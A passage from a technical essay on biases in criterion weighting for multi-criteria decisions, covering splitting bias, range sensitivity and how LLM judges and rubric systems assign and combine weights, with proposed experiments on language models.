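Weighting in stages stops the number of parts from affecting the total, but the total can still be wrong. The third criterion gets 0.253 when its real weight is 0.2. Weighting in stages can also give worse results than a flat list. Marttunen and colleagues give the example of a criterion with two parts and another with five, where all seven parts matter equally. Each part should get 1/7, or 0.143, so the larger criterion should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller one. With k at 0.4, the person instead gives them 0.629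 and 0.371. Each part of the larger criterion then gets 0.126, and each part of the smaller one gets 0.186. A flat list of the seven parts would have given the correct weights, because the correct weights are equal in this example.

Suppose a criterion with real weight W is one of N main criteria, and its parts make up m of the n items in a flat list. Under the equal-start model, the error in the criterion's total weight is k(1/N − W) with staged weighting and k(m/n − W) with a flat list. Staged weighting is therefore more accurate when W is closer to 1/N, an equal share among the main criteria, than to m/n, the criterion's share of the items. Staged weighting suits a department that has split a minor criterion into many parts. If a criterion has many parts because it covers many important things, a flat list may be more accurate.

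Two weightings of the same problem can also reveal the size of the bias. Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electricity company to weight environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power system, once in stages and once without a hierarchy. The answers supported their model, which they then used to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias. In the simple version above, a person who gives the third criterion 0.36 in a flat list and 0.253 in stages reveals a k of

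(0.36 − 0.253) / (3/5 − 1/3) = 0.4

Solving the formula for w gives the real weight, 0.2. The correction assumes that k is the same in both tasks and that nothing else caused the difference, so an analyst should confirm the result with the person before using it.

### Evidence from real decisions

Marttunen and colleagues also looked for these patterns in 61 published analyses of environmental and energy decisions. These contained 230 sets of weights, some from individuals and some averaged over groups. Nearly all the analyses whose papers described the weighting procedure used staged weighting, and only five of the 61 hierarchies had branches of equal size.

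Marttunen and colleagues compared the branch with the fewest items to the one with the most in 103 sets of weights from uneven hierarchies. The average weight per item was higher in the smallest branch in 71% of the sets. In 32%, the two branches had roughly equal total weights. They call this pattern asymmetry bias.

The equal-start model predicts this pattern, but real priorities could also produce some of it. Analysts may give a concern its own branch because it is important. For instance, cost stood alone as a main criterion in 13 of the analyses. The researchers also found 20 sets in which the most important item was outside the branch with the highest weight. In 17 of them, the item's branch was the smallest. This is partly arithmetic, since a branch with a modest weight can contain the top item only if few other items share that weight.

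Marttunen and colleagues report no support for equalising bias in 96 sets of weights for two to four main criteria. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the two were nearly equal in only 5% of the sets.

These figures show that people don't simply give every criterion the same weight, but they don't rule out a partial pull towards equal weights. For example, if three criteria have real weights of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03 and k is 0.4, the stated weights are 0.43, 0.42 and 0.15. An unbiased person whose real weights were 0.43, 0.42 and 0.15 would give the same answers. Only an outside standard or a second version of the question could distinguish the two cases.

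In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, the ratio of the highest weight to the lowest grew as the number of criteria increased. Marttunen and colleagues also count this finding against equalising bias, but it too is compatible with a partial pull towards equal weights. The equal-start model predicts the same pattern. In the earlier table, the ratio rises from 1.7 with three items to 3.2 with five, because splitting creates items with very small real weights.

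Several studies found that the average weight of a criterion across many people is close to 1/n, where n is the number of criteria. This is poor evidence that individuals weight criteria equally. With two criteria, if half of a group gives fairness 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 even though nobody chose a weight near that.

Long lists have a drawback even without bias. In the analyses with more than 15 items, 71% of the items had a weight of 0.05 or less. In three cases, the five to eight least important items together weighed as much as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues recommend looking for ways to simplify any list with more than 15 items.

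### Rating every item on a rubric

Rubrics for LLM judges often have many items, and some systems ask a model to set the weights by rating each one. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, use a simple formula. The model rates an item's importance aᵢ from 1 to 5, and the item's weight is its share of all the ratings:

wᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ

This formula can give a criterion more weight simply because it was split. Suppose a model rates cost-effectiveness 5 and fairness 3. The weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and Option A beats Option B by 65 to 58.25. Fairness is then split into regional and income parts, and each option keeps its fairness score on both. If the model rates each part 3, the weight of cost-effectiveness falls to 5/11, or 0.45, and B wins by 62 to 58.2.

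The model's ratings of 3 and 3 are sensible answers to the question of how important each item is, since both parts of an important concern can be important. But the formula treats the ratings as shares of a total, so the model would have to answer 2 and 1 to keep fairness at its old weight. If the list split fairness into five parts, no set of ratings would keep the old weight, because even giving each part the lowest rating, 1, adds up to 5.

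The scale also limits how much weight one item can have. On a list of 20 items, an item rated 5 gets a weight of at most 5/24, or 0.21, even if every other item is rated 1. AHP has a similar limit when each comparison stays within its 1-to-9 scale. Marttunen and colleagues cite maximum weights of 0.75 with four criteria and 0.50 with ten.

Qian and colleagues use the formula in ARTS-Hybrid, a system that writes rubrics by repeatedly splitting criteria into finer ones. The system first splits the criteria rated most important, adjusting for how finely it has already divided them. If the search stops before making every possible split, the most important criteria will tend to have the most items. They would then gain weight both from their high ratings and from their number of items.

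*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with rubrics that weight all items equally. In one example, three overlapping items all reward the same recommendation, so a response that makes it gets credit three times and beats a more informative one. The parts of a properly split criterion cover different things, unlike overlapping items, but equal weighting gives extra total weight in both cases.

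Their alternative is to ask a model which of two items is more important, for every pair and in both orders. If both answers favour the same item, it counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number such as 2. Otherwise the two items count as equal. The weights then come from the principal eigenvector, as in AHP.

This method doesn't protect against splitting either. Suppose α is 2 and the model picks cost-effectiveness as more important than fairness, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If the list divides fairness into three equally important parts, cost-effectiveness still wins each comparison, but its weight falls to 0.4. Each part gets 0.2, so fairness rises to 0.6 in total. Even if the model represents each part as much less important than fairness as a whole, its answers can't show this because they only name the winner. The consistency ratio is 0 before and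 after the split, so it doesn't reveal the change.

The same method can also lower a weight. If the list instead splits cost-effectiveness into two equally important parts, and fairness ranks above each of them, the weight of cost-effectiveness falls from 0.67 to 0.5. This resembles the finding of Pöyhönen and colleagues and happens for a similar reason, which is that the answers give little more than a ranking.

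Other systems fix the weight of each group before dividing it. *CritLens* (2026) describes a tool that helps people choose products using reviews. A language model proposes four to six main criteria with two to four parts each, compares only items within the same group, and multiplies the weights down each branch. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has a rubric with 129 items. Finance experts set each category's weight regardless of how many items it contains, so adding items to a category splits the same weight among more of them.

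Both designs stop a category from gaining weight just because it is split into more parts. They are still open to asymmetry bias, because whoever sets the category weights must account for how much each category covers. In CritLens, a main criterion with four parts would need twice the weight of one with two if all six parts mattered equally.

Even experts can assign questionable weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each item was. Across the 48 rubrics that could be compared, the average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of them it was negative, meaning that the experts tended to give more weight to items the panel considered less necessary. Checking the wording of individual items cannot reveal this mismatch.

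### Whether item weights change the result

The choice of formula sometimes matters surprisingly little, given how easily these formulas distort weights. Qian and colleagues arranged expert-written rubric items into trees and compared flat weighting with weighting through the tree, keeping the items and the judge's verdicts on them the same. They measured how often the better of two responses got the higher weighted total.

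| Weighting | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |

Adding another weighting scheme to either version changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the items matters more than how a system combines them. Trees did help with other tasks. Models that built a tree came up with slightly more of the items experts listed, and judges detected violations more accurately when the prompt showed which branch an item belonged to.

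The comparison does not test splitting bias, because nobody split an item and asked for new weights. Accuracy on pairs of responses is also a coarse measure. If one response satisfies nearly everything the other does and more, almost any weights will give it the higher score.

Yang and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect. Averaged over six benchmarks, equal weights identified the preferred response 73.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for weights that a model assigned directly and 75.7% for the pairwise method. They chose the pairwise method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate its result. A rival method that reduces the weight of items with correlated results reached 74.7% without using any judgments of importance, so much of the available gain may come from avoiding double counting.

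Rankings of whole AI systems are even less sensitive to changes in the weights. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, uses weights that clinicians set for each scenario. Replacing them with equal weights left the model ranking almost unchanged (correlation 0.996), and no model moved more than two places. The same model ranked first in all 200 trials that added random noise to the weights.

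Such a ranking averages over many scenarios with different rubrics, so errors in the weights largely cancel. They don't cancel in a policy choice, which may have two close options and a single list of criteria. Even on a benchmark, errors would add up if the rubrics always described one kind of quality in more detail than another, and random noise cannot show the effect of such a pattern. The pattern would matter more for a judge that only counts how many criteria each option wins, and for a rubric that also serves as a reward in training.

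### Splitting an item without changing its weight

Splitting a criterion can change the total score even when the criterion's total weight stays the same. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied medical benchmarks in which an LLM judge checks answers against items worth set numbers of points. Some items bundle several requirements, with phrases such as "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They replaced each bundled item worth P points with N separate items worth P/N each, and had the same judge grade the same answers again.

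For an item that is worth 8 points and lists four requirements, the points change as follows.

| Requirements met | "At least one of" | "All of" | Four separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The requirements are worth 8 points in every column, so their weight wⱼ in the additive value model stays the same. The score vⱼ changes from the best or worst result among the parts to their average, which gives partial credit. Splitting bias would occur if someone assigned the four separate items more or fewer than 8 points in total.

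Scores on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 clinical conversations, moved in the predicted directions. Splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations that contained them, while splitting "all of" items raised scores by 19 points. If the judge had simply become stricter or more lenient the second time, both changes would have been in the same direction.

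Splitting has the opposite effect on items that deduct points, because an answer that makes only one of the errors in an "at least one of" penalty loses fewer points once the penalty is split. This explains why splitting all the bundled items lowered scores on HealthBench Professional but mostly raised them on MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one of" items are penalties. Splitting did not change the ranking of the models on either benchmark.

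Dixit and Hosseini advise authors to write bundled requirements as separate items, but they acknowledge that the original bundled rule may be what a clinician intended. The same question arises when a department wants a policy that is fair to both regions and income groups, because scoring the two separately lets a very good result on one make up for a bad result on the other. Someone who splits a criterion should therefore check that the parts can substitute for each other, as well as their total weight.

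### Probabilities over divided categories

Probabilities offer a related test because they must also add up when someone splits a category. If exactly one of three labels is correct, their probabilities must sum to 1. People who judge such possibilities separately tend to give probabilities that sum to more than 1. Support theory, a psychological account of these judgments, also predicts that people will think an event more likely when a question spells out the ways it could happen.

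In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked about each label separately. The probabilities from the decision model Jev summed to 1.14 on average, and those from the language model Qwen3.8-27B summed to 0.71. When a single question offered all three labels, Jev's probabilities always summed to 1.

Jev gave each label 0.047 too much on average, so the total for three labels includes this excess three times. The k/n term in the equal-start model has a similar effect, since each part of a split criterion adds its own share of unwarranted weight. Qwen's error had the opposite sign, so splitting a criterion more finely would tend to lower its total.

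Even for one model, the direction of the bias can depend on how researchers obtain the answer. Qwen's total of 0.71 comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the average for a single label was almost correct, which implies a sum of about 1.03. Jev's probabilities and Qwen's next-word probabilities were both lower for "the label is B or C" than for "the label is not A", although the two mean the same thing here, so neither showed the other human pattern.

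Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) studied a closer parallel to splitting in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*. They gave multiple-choice questions about images to models that return a probability for each option, then merged some of the options. In one case, a model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98, but gave only 0.31 to a merged option that included "upper left" and "bottom right". Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than its members had received separately. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, gave it 5.4 points less.

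For the smallest model, the average strength of the options being merged predicted the merged option's strength much better than their sum did. Importance ratings from 1 to 5 behave similarly if a model gives fairness a 3 and each of its parts a 3. If weights followed the same pattern, splitting a criterion into two parts would nearly double the parts' combined weight relative to the other criteria, compared with leaving it whole.

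Training on the correct answers did not remove the error, but training on regrouped versions of the same question reduced it. Noh and colleagues used one set of target probabilities for all versions, so a merged option's target was the sum of its members' targets. This reduced the smallest model's inconsistency across regrouped questions from 14.8 to 5.8 points. A developer could try the same with weights by training a model to give a criterion the same total weight however the list divides it.

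These results show that some models add up parts incorrectly, but they do not establish that the same happens with weights, which are not facts a model can recall.

### A direct test on models

Searches found no direct test of splitting bias in weights that language models supply. Such a test would cost little to run. A researcher could ask a model to weight four criteria for a decision, with the weights summing to 1, then split one criterion into two, three or four parts and ask again in a new conversation. The equal-start model predicts that the split criterion's total weight would rise as follows.

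| Number of parts | Rise if k is 0.4 | Rise if all items get equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Both versions of the prompt should contain the same facts and describe the criterion at about the same length, so the unsplit version should name the parts in its description. Both must also state the worst and best levels, and the improvements on the parts must together equal the improvement on the whole.

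The items need to be listed in random order, because splitting a criterion changes the positions of others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when judges scored several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's position affected its scores in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The tests measured scores, not weights, but position could affect weights too.

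Splitting the most important criterion in some prompts and the least important in others would help identify the cause. Under the equal-start model, both criteria gain the same amount of weight. If the language model's answers mainly follow a ranking, the most important criterion may lose weight, because its parts can rank below criteria it used to outrank. The researcher should also compare ways of asking, including points that sum to 100, ratings from 1 to 5, swing weighting and weighting in stages. Ratings need separate treatment because the formula can produce a rise in weight even if the language model rates each item reasonably.

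A modest number of repetitions would be enough for one model and one decision. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, 20 conversations for each version give the difference between versions a standard error of about 0.016, so even the smallest predicted rise, 0.06, would be easy to detect. Testing many decisions matters more than further repetition, because a model might handle fairness well and still give too much weight to a finely divided list of environmental harms.

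## The range of outcomes and the set of options shown

Adding or removing an option can change the gap between a criterion's worst and best levels, and when it does, the weights have to change too. The list of criteria stays the same, unlike when a criterion is split.

### The range rule

Suppose a department is comparing bids to build a bridge. The bids differ by up to £10 million in cost and up to 12 months in delay, and an official gives the two criteria equal weights. Those weights make avoiding 12 months of delay worth £10 million, or about £833,000 a month.

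The most expensive bidders then withdraw, and the remaining bids differ in cost by at most £2 million. Delay still spans 12 months. A month is still worth £833,000, so the 12 months are worth £10 million, five times the new gap in cost. The weights must therefore become 1/6 for cost and 5/6 for delay. If the official keeps the weights equal, 12 months count for only £2 million, and the value of a month falls to £167,000, a fifth of what it was.

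The general rule follows in one step. Suppose value rises in a straight line with the outcome, and one unit of criterion j, such as a pound or a month, is worth uⱼ. Going from worst to best across a gap of Rⱼ units is then worth uⱼRⱼ, so

wᵢ / wⱼ = (uᵢ / uⱼ) × (Rᵢ / Rⱼ)

The person's priorities fix uᵢ / uⱼ, so the ratio of the weights must grow in proportion to the gap. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the version for weights that sum to one. If the gap on a criterion changes by a factor T and the other gaps stay the same, its weight w becomes

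w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

For the bridge, w is 0.5 and T is 0.2, which gives 0.1 / 0.6, or 1/6. When value follows a curve, T measures the change in the range of value, not the change in the physical range. The house buyer described earlier valued a fall in price from £220,000 to £180,000 as highly as a further fall to £120,000. If the most expensive house on the list now costs £180,000, the price range shrinks to 60% of its old size, but the range of value halves, so T is 0.5.

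Breaking the rule can change which bid wins. Suppose one of the remaining bids costs £2 million less than another but finishes four months later. Four months are worth £3.3 million, so the quicker bid is better. With the old equal weights, the four months count for only £0.67 million, and the cheaper bid wins. Someone could also exploit this error by adding a bid too expensive to win, which would widen the range of costs and make each pound count for less if the weights stayed the same.

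### A sensitivity coefficient

The share of the required adjustment that someone makes is

S = change in log(wᵢ / wⱼ) ÷ change in log(Rᵢ / Rⱼ)

A coefficient of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. When the gap in cost shrinks from £10 million to £2 million, the official's new weights depend on S as follows.

| Sensitivity coefficient | Weight on cost | Weight on delay | Implied value of a month |
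|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | £833,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.77 | £557,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | £373,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | £249,000 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | £167,000 |

The quicker bid wins only if a month is worth more than £500,000, which requires a coefficient above 0.68. An official who makes half the adjustment still picks the wrong bid.

Many published results use an older measure, the range sensitivity index, which von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) developed in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. It also runs from 0 to 1, but it compares the ratios of the weights without taking logarithms, so its value depends on whether the range narrows or widens. Suppose the official gives cost a weight of 0.5 with the wide gap and 0.375 with the narrow one. The ratio of cost to delay falls from 1 to 0.6 when it should fall to 0.2, which gives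 an index of 0.5. If the official sees the narrow gap first and gives the same two weights, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.67 when it should rise by a factor of 5, and the index is 0.17. The coefficient S is 0.32 in both cases.

### How far people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a gas plant, then changed the range of one criterion and asked again. They told the students to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. Most of the required changes were small, so ordinary variation between answers may have hidden some real adjustment. The errors changed the best option in only 3 of the 40 cases.

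A second experiment used a much simpler task. Three cars did 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, and the experimenter gave fuel economy twice as much weight as the car's mass. The students then learned that a discovery had doubled every car's mileage, which should have raised the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students in one group, 24 said the weights should not change and only 5 gave the right answer. A second group had to state a new ratio, and 14 of the 21 students who gave a usable change moved it in the wrong direction.

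Those 14 may have had a good reason. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, but going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student who thought about fuel bills would conclude that the gap in fuel use had halved. The experimenter scored each extra mile per gallon as equally valuable, so 4:1 was correct by that scoring, but the example was a poor test of intuition.

Fischer (1995) later compared direct importance ratings, swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Participants weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its holiday, which ranged from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25, as Baron (2000) describes in *Measuring value tradeoffs*. Doubling the range of holiday should double its weight relative to salary. Direct ratings hardly changed, and the weights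 from the other two methods changed by less than they should have. Monat (2009) lists the results on the older index in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

| Method in Fischer's experiments | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Tradeoff procedure | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of the range when a question makes them compare one gap in value with another. The tradeoff procedure requires this comparison, but rating importance does not. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results fit this explanation. Their two methods had an average index of 0.34, and the weights they inferred by regression adjusted to the range better than direct ratios did.

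AHP also has people judge importance. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) found that weights from AHP and direct ratios responded significantly less to the range than weights from swing weighting and tradeoffs did. Lin used the "bottom-up" form of AHP, in which people compare the options before they weight the criteria, so having just seen the options was apparently not enough to make them adjust their weights to the range.

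Monat concludes from this literature that people "do not and cannot" adjust properly, but some of the studies on the list did not measure that adjustment. Beattie and Baron (1991) asked people to rate whole options, such as a purchase with a certain price and travel time, and worked out how much money made up for an extra hour of travel. That rate corresponds to uᵢ / uⱼ in the range rule, so it should stay the same when the range changes. It did stay the same in five experiments, which Monat counts as evidence of insensitivity to range and Baron presents as good news.

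Mellers and Cooke (1994), however, found that trade-off rates changed with the range, for example when people judged how far a flat was from campus. Baron then asked 53 people how much they would pay to save travel time when buying a CD player, and how much longer they would travel to save money. When the purchase was a television at three times the price, the implied value of an hour was 1.8 to 2 times as high. An hour is worth the same whatever someone is buying, but these people apparently judged a saving as a proportion of the price.

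People also respond too little to the size of a risk reduction when they put a price on safety. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee and colleagues in which people would pay only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of road injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the payment should triple when the benefit triples, the sensitivity coefficient is log 1.2 / log 3, or 0.17.

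One remedy is to show people what their answers imply. The analyst could tell the official that equal weights imply that avoiding a month of delay is worth £167,000, and ask whether that is right. When Baron and colleagues used such checks with judgments about health, people raised no serious objections to revising their answers, and different ways of measuring their priorities then agreed more often.

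### Fixed scales and general importance

Monat proposes correcting the scales rather than the weights. In one example, a buyer chooses among an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord is best on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other criteria 0.1 each. If the analyst scales each criterion so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, the Cavalier gets 7 points for being $200 cheaper than the Accord, while the Accord gets 3 for being best on the other three criteria.

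The ends of a global scale do not depend on the options. The buyer names a price that would be excellent, say $12,000, and one that would be terrible, say $20,000. The three prices then score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. With global scales for all four criteria and the buyer's original weights, the Accord wins with 5.5 points, ahead of the Saturn with 5.0 and the Cavalier with 4.9. Monat's published totals give the Accord a bigger lead, but those totals still use the stretched scales for performance and style.

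In theory, fixed scales with fixed weights give the same ranking as stretched scales with fully adjusted weights. Full adjustment here would give price a weight of about 0.18. Monat argues that people handle the fixed scales better. Even with an index of 0.62, as for Fischer's swing weights, price would keep a weight of 0.51 and the Cavalier would still win.

That comparison understates how sensitive swing weighting is to range, because the same index corresponds to a different sensitivity coefficient in each case. When a range doubles, as in Fischer's task, an index of 0.62 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.70. In the car example, where the price range shrinks from $8,000 to $200, it corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.35. If someone kept a coefficient of 0.70 for such a large change, price would get a weight of 0.31, and the Accord would win by 6.9 to 3.1.

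Monat also tested the two approaches by having 42 students and staff compare similar cars. Global scales ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier for every participant. Swing weighting ranked the Accord first for 98% of them and the Saturn above the Cavalier for 86%. Monat treats the Saturn as the correct choice of those two, but the Cavalier was $100 cheaper, and a buyer who cares little about style could reasonably prefer it. Of two similar tests, with televisions and guitars, one favoured global scales and the other showed no clear difference. The financial criterion varied by only 1% to 4% in every test, so the results are weak evidence about decisions with larger differences. Participants mostly found importance ratings easier to give.

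The weights may also be insensitive to the ends of the global scale. Monat's participants named widely varying ends and rated importance without reference to them. The worst acceptable price averaged about $31,000, but one person named $60,000. With a best price of $18,000, moving the worst from $31,000 to $60,000 widens the range from $13,000 to $42,000. If the weight stays the same, each $1,000 then counts for less than a third as much.

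The defence of importance ratings is that people answer a different but sensible question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind when they call something important, so they see no reason to revise their answer when an analyst changes a few options. Monat gives the example of someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money. If asked about trillions of dollars, this person would probably say they hadn't meant amounts like that.

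People may well mean this, but it doesn't give a usable weight, because nobody has written down the range they have in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights that people gave with only an intuitive range in mind and found them no better than weights given for stated ranges. Monat objects that Von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the ends of a global scale.

Combining the two proposals avoids most of these difficulties. The analyst fixes the ends of each scale before seeing the options, then asks a swing question about the gap between those ends. The range rule shows that this counts the range only once, not twice as Monat suspects. The weight is uⱼRⱼ for the fixed gap Rⱼ, and an option that covers a tenth of the gap gains a tenth of that value. Adding or removing an option then changes neither the scores nor the weights.

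### The nearest tests on language models

Searches found no direct test of whether language models change the weights they give criteria when the range of outcomes changes. Jo and colleagues measured "range sensitivity", but they used the term for sensitivity to the numbers on the answer scale.

A model can adjust its weights to the range of outcomes only if the prompt states the worst and best levels. Many prompts, including those of Han and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, ask about importance without stating them. If a prompt about the bridge leaves out the levels, it is the same whether the bids differ by £2 million or £10 million. Apart from random variation, the weights must be the same too, so the coefficient is 0 however capable the model is. The model may assume a range typical of the bridges in its training data, but the analyst cannot see which range.

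The closest experiment comes from economic research on what people would pay for things that have no market price. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household how to vote on policies for cleaner rivers and lakes, at yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000. A policy should be worth at least as much as any smaller policy it contains. The models almost always passed this test when the larger policy improved water quality more. When the larger policy covered a larger region, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local area inside it in five of eight comparisons.

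These tests check only the direction of the response, so a model that would pay $1 more for a much larger improvement passes. Theory doesn't specify how much larger the payment should be, because a household may care mostly about its own river. The range rule is stricter because it specifies exactly how much the ratio of the weights must change.

The question format also affected the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When an earlier round asked for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Its open-ended answers therefore set a limit on cost that its votes did not reflect. The prompt always listed "No" first, and the researchers have not yet tested whether this order contributed to the yes votes.

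*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) suggests that comparing several gaps in one prompt may help. Marks and Vollberg had models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted curves in which the strength of the feeling grows as the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, so ρ measures the response to size in the same way as the sensitivity coefficient.

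| How two models rated the amounts | Typical ρ |
|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| All in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 |

With a ρ of 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by only 15%. The pattern was similar for percentage gains and losses on shares. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 answered in all three ways. Feelings about money need not be proportional to the amount, so a low ρ is not an error in itself, but it would be an error in a weight. An analyst who asks a model to rate the value of each improvement in a separate prompt therefore risks getting nearly the same number for a large improvement and a small one.

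### An experiment on range sensitivity

A researcher could test this with the bridge. Each conversation would state the worst and best levels of cost and delay and ask for weights. The gap in delay would stay at 12 months, while the gap in cost would be £2 million, £5 million or £10 million. The sensitivity coefficient is the slope of the line when the log of the weight ratio is plotted against the log of the gap in cost. The researcher should compare plain importance ratings, importance ratings with the levels stated, swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure. If models behave like people, the coefficient will rise in roughly that order.

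As with the splitting test, 20 conversations per version would be enough. Choosing criteria for which value rises in a straight line is harder. Money is a fairly safe choice if the sums are small compared with the budget, but the first month of delay might matter far more than the twelfth, so the gap in delay should stay fixed.

A pull towards equal weights would also lower the coefficient. Under the equal-start model with k at 0.4, the weight on cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 instead of 0.17, giving a coefficient of 0.53 even if the language model adjusts fully for the range. To separate the two causes, some prompts could describe a client who would pay £167,000 to avoid a month of delay. The correct weights are then 0.83 for cost and 0.17 for delay with the £10 million gap, and 0.5 each with the £2 million gap. A pull towards equality would distort the weights for the wide gap but not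 for the narrow one. Range insensitivity would make the weights similar in both cases, so at least one set would be wrong.

Another version should add an expensive bid to the list but keep the stated ends of the cost scale the same. The weights should then not change. If a model changes the weight on cost anyway, it is responding to the list of bids rather than to the difference between the stated ends, which the weight refers to.

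### Scores that depend on the other items

The set of options can also affect the scores. To save money, people often ask a model to score many items in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether the verdict on an item depends on the others in its batch. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items, in batches of 25, for each of three tasks: flagging harmful comments, marking short student answers and giving star ratings to reviews.

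Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harm and student answers. As controls, the researchers made trivial changes to the same batches, such as relabeling the items or rewording the instruction. The most disruptive of these changes altered 4% to 8% of decisions. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in new batches.

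Star ratings were much steadier, with new batches changing only 3% to 4% of decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars. The models also agreed closely with the true ratings on this task, so the batch seems to have little effect on clear cases. Judging a policy's fairness is probably more like the harm task.

Checks of average accuracy would mostly miss this problem. Batching changed the five models' agreement with human labels by at most 0.033, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because some items' scores rose while others fell. Under the researchers' statistical model, even if the batch accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores, 4.5% of decisions change when the cut-off is at the median.

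Most of the effect came from the order of the items and the position of the item being judged. The choice of other items in the batch accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation between batches in the most precise estimate. Shuffling a batch and taking a majority vote therefore helps only partly, and 52% to 60% of the changes remained after votes over nine orders. Batching also moved some verdicts consistently in one direction. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them individually and 31% in batches.

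Xie and Alanwar formed their batches at random, so they did not test whether one extreme item shifts the scores of the rest. People rate things relative to the range they see, and a model that did the same would bring the range problem into the scores. Suppose adding a very unfair policy makes the model compress the fairness scores of all the other policies into the top half of the scale. This would in effect halve the weight on fairness when comparing those policies. An analyst can test for this by scoring the options with and without an extreme one.

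Scores and weights therefore need different prompts. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time, and most of the extra cost disappears if the system stores and reuses the shared instructions. Setting a weight, however, means comparing gaps, so the prompt needs to show all of them together.

### Context and choice

An analyst can also infer weights from choices, but the surrounding text may change the choices without changing the weights. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts included a cue to buy for pleasure, such as having earned a small treat, and others a practical cue, such as making a routine purchase. According to the psychological theory they tested, a pleasure cue makes people care more about quality and less about price.

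The choices shifted as they do in people. On average, models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product after a pleasure cue as after a practical one. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably less affected.

To see whether the weights had changed, the researchers varied the prices and descriptions slightly and measured how strongly the choices responded, which was possible for ten models. They predicted less sensitivity to price and more to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, close to the 25% expected if each change were equally likely to go either way, independently of the other. In 12%, both changes went the opposite way, and in the other 62%, only one was as predicted.

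The models were not choosing at random. Doubling the price of the premium product relative to the standard one lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44 points. A simple formula shows how a cue can change the choices anyway. Let the premium product's advantage be

w(quality) × Δquality − w(price) × Δprice + b

where Δquality and Δprice are the differences between the two products, and b is a general leaning towards the premium one. A higher b makes the model choose the premium product more often at every price, with both weights unchanged.

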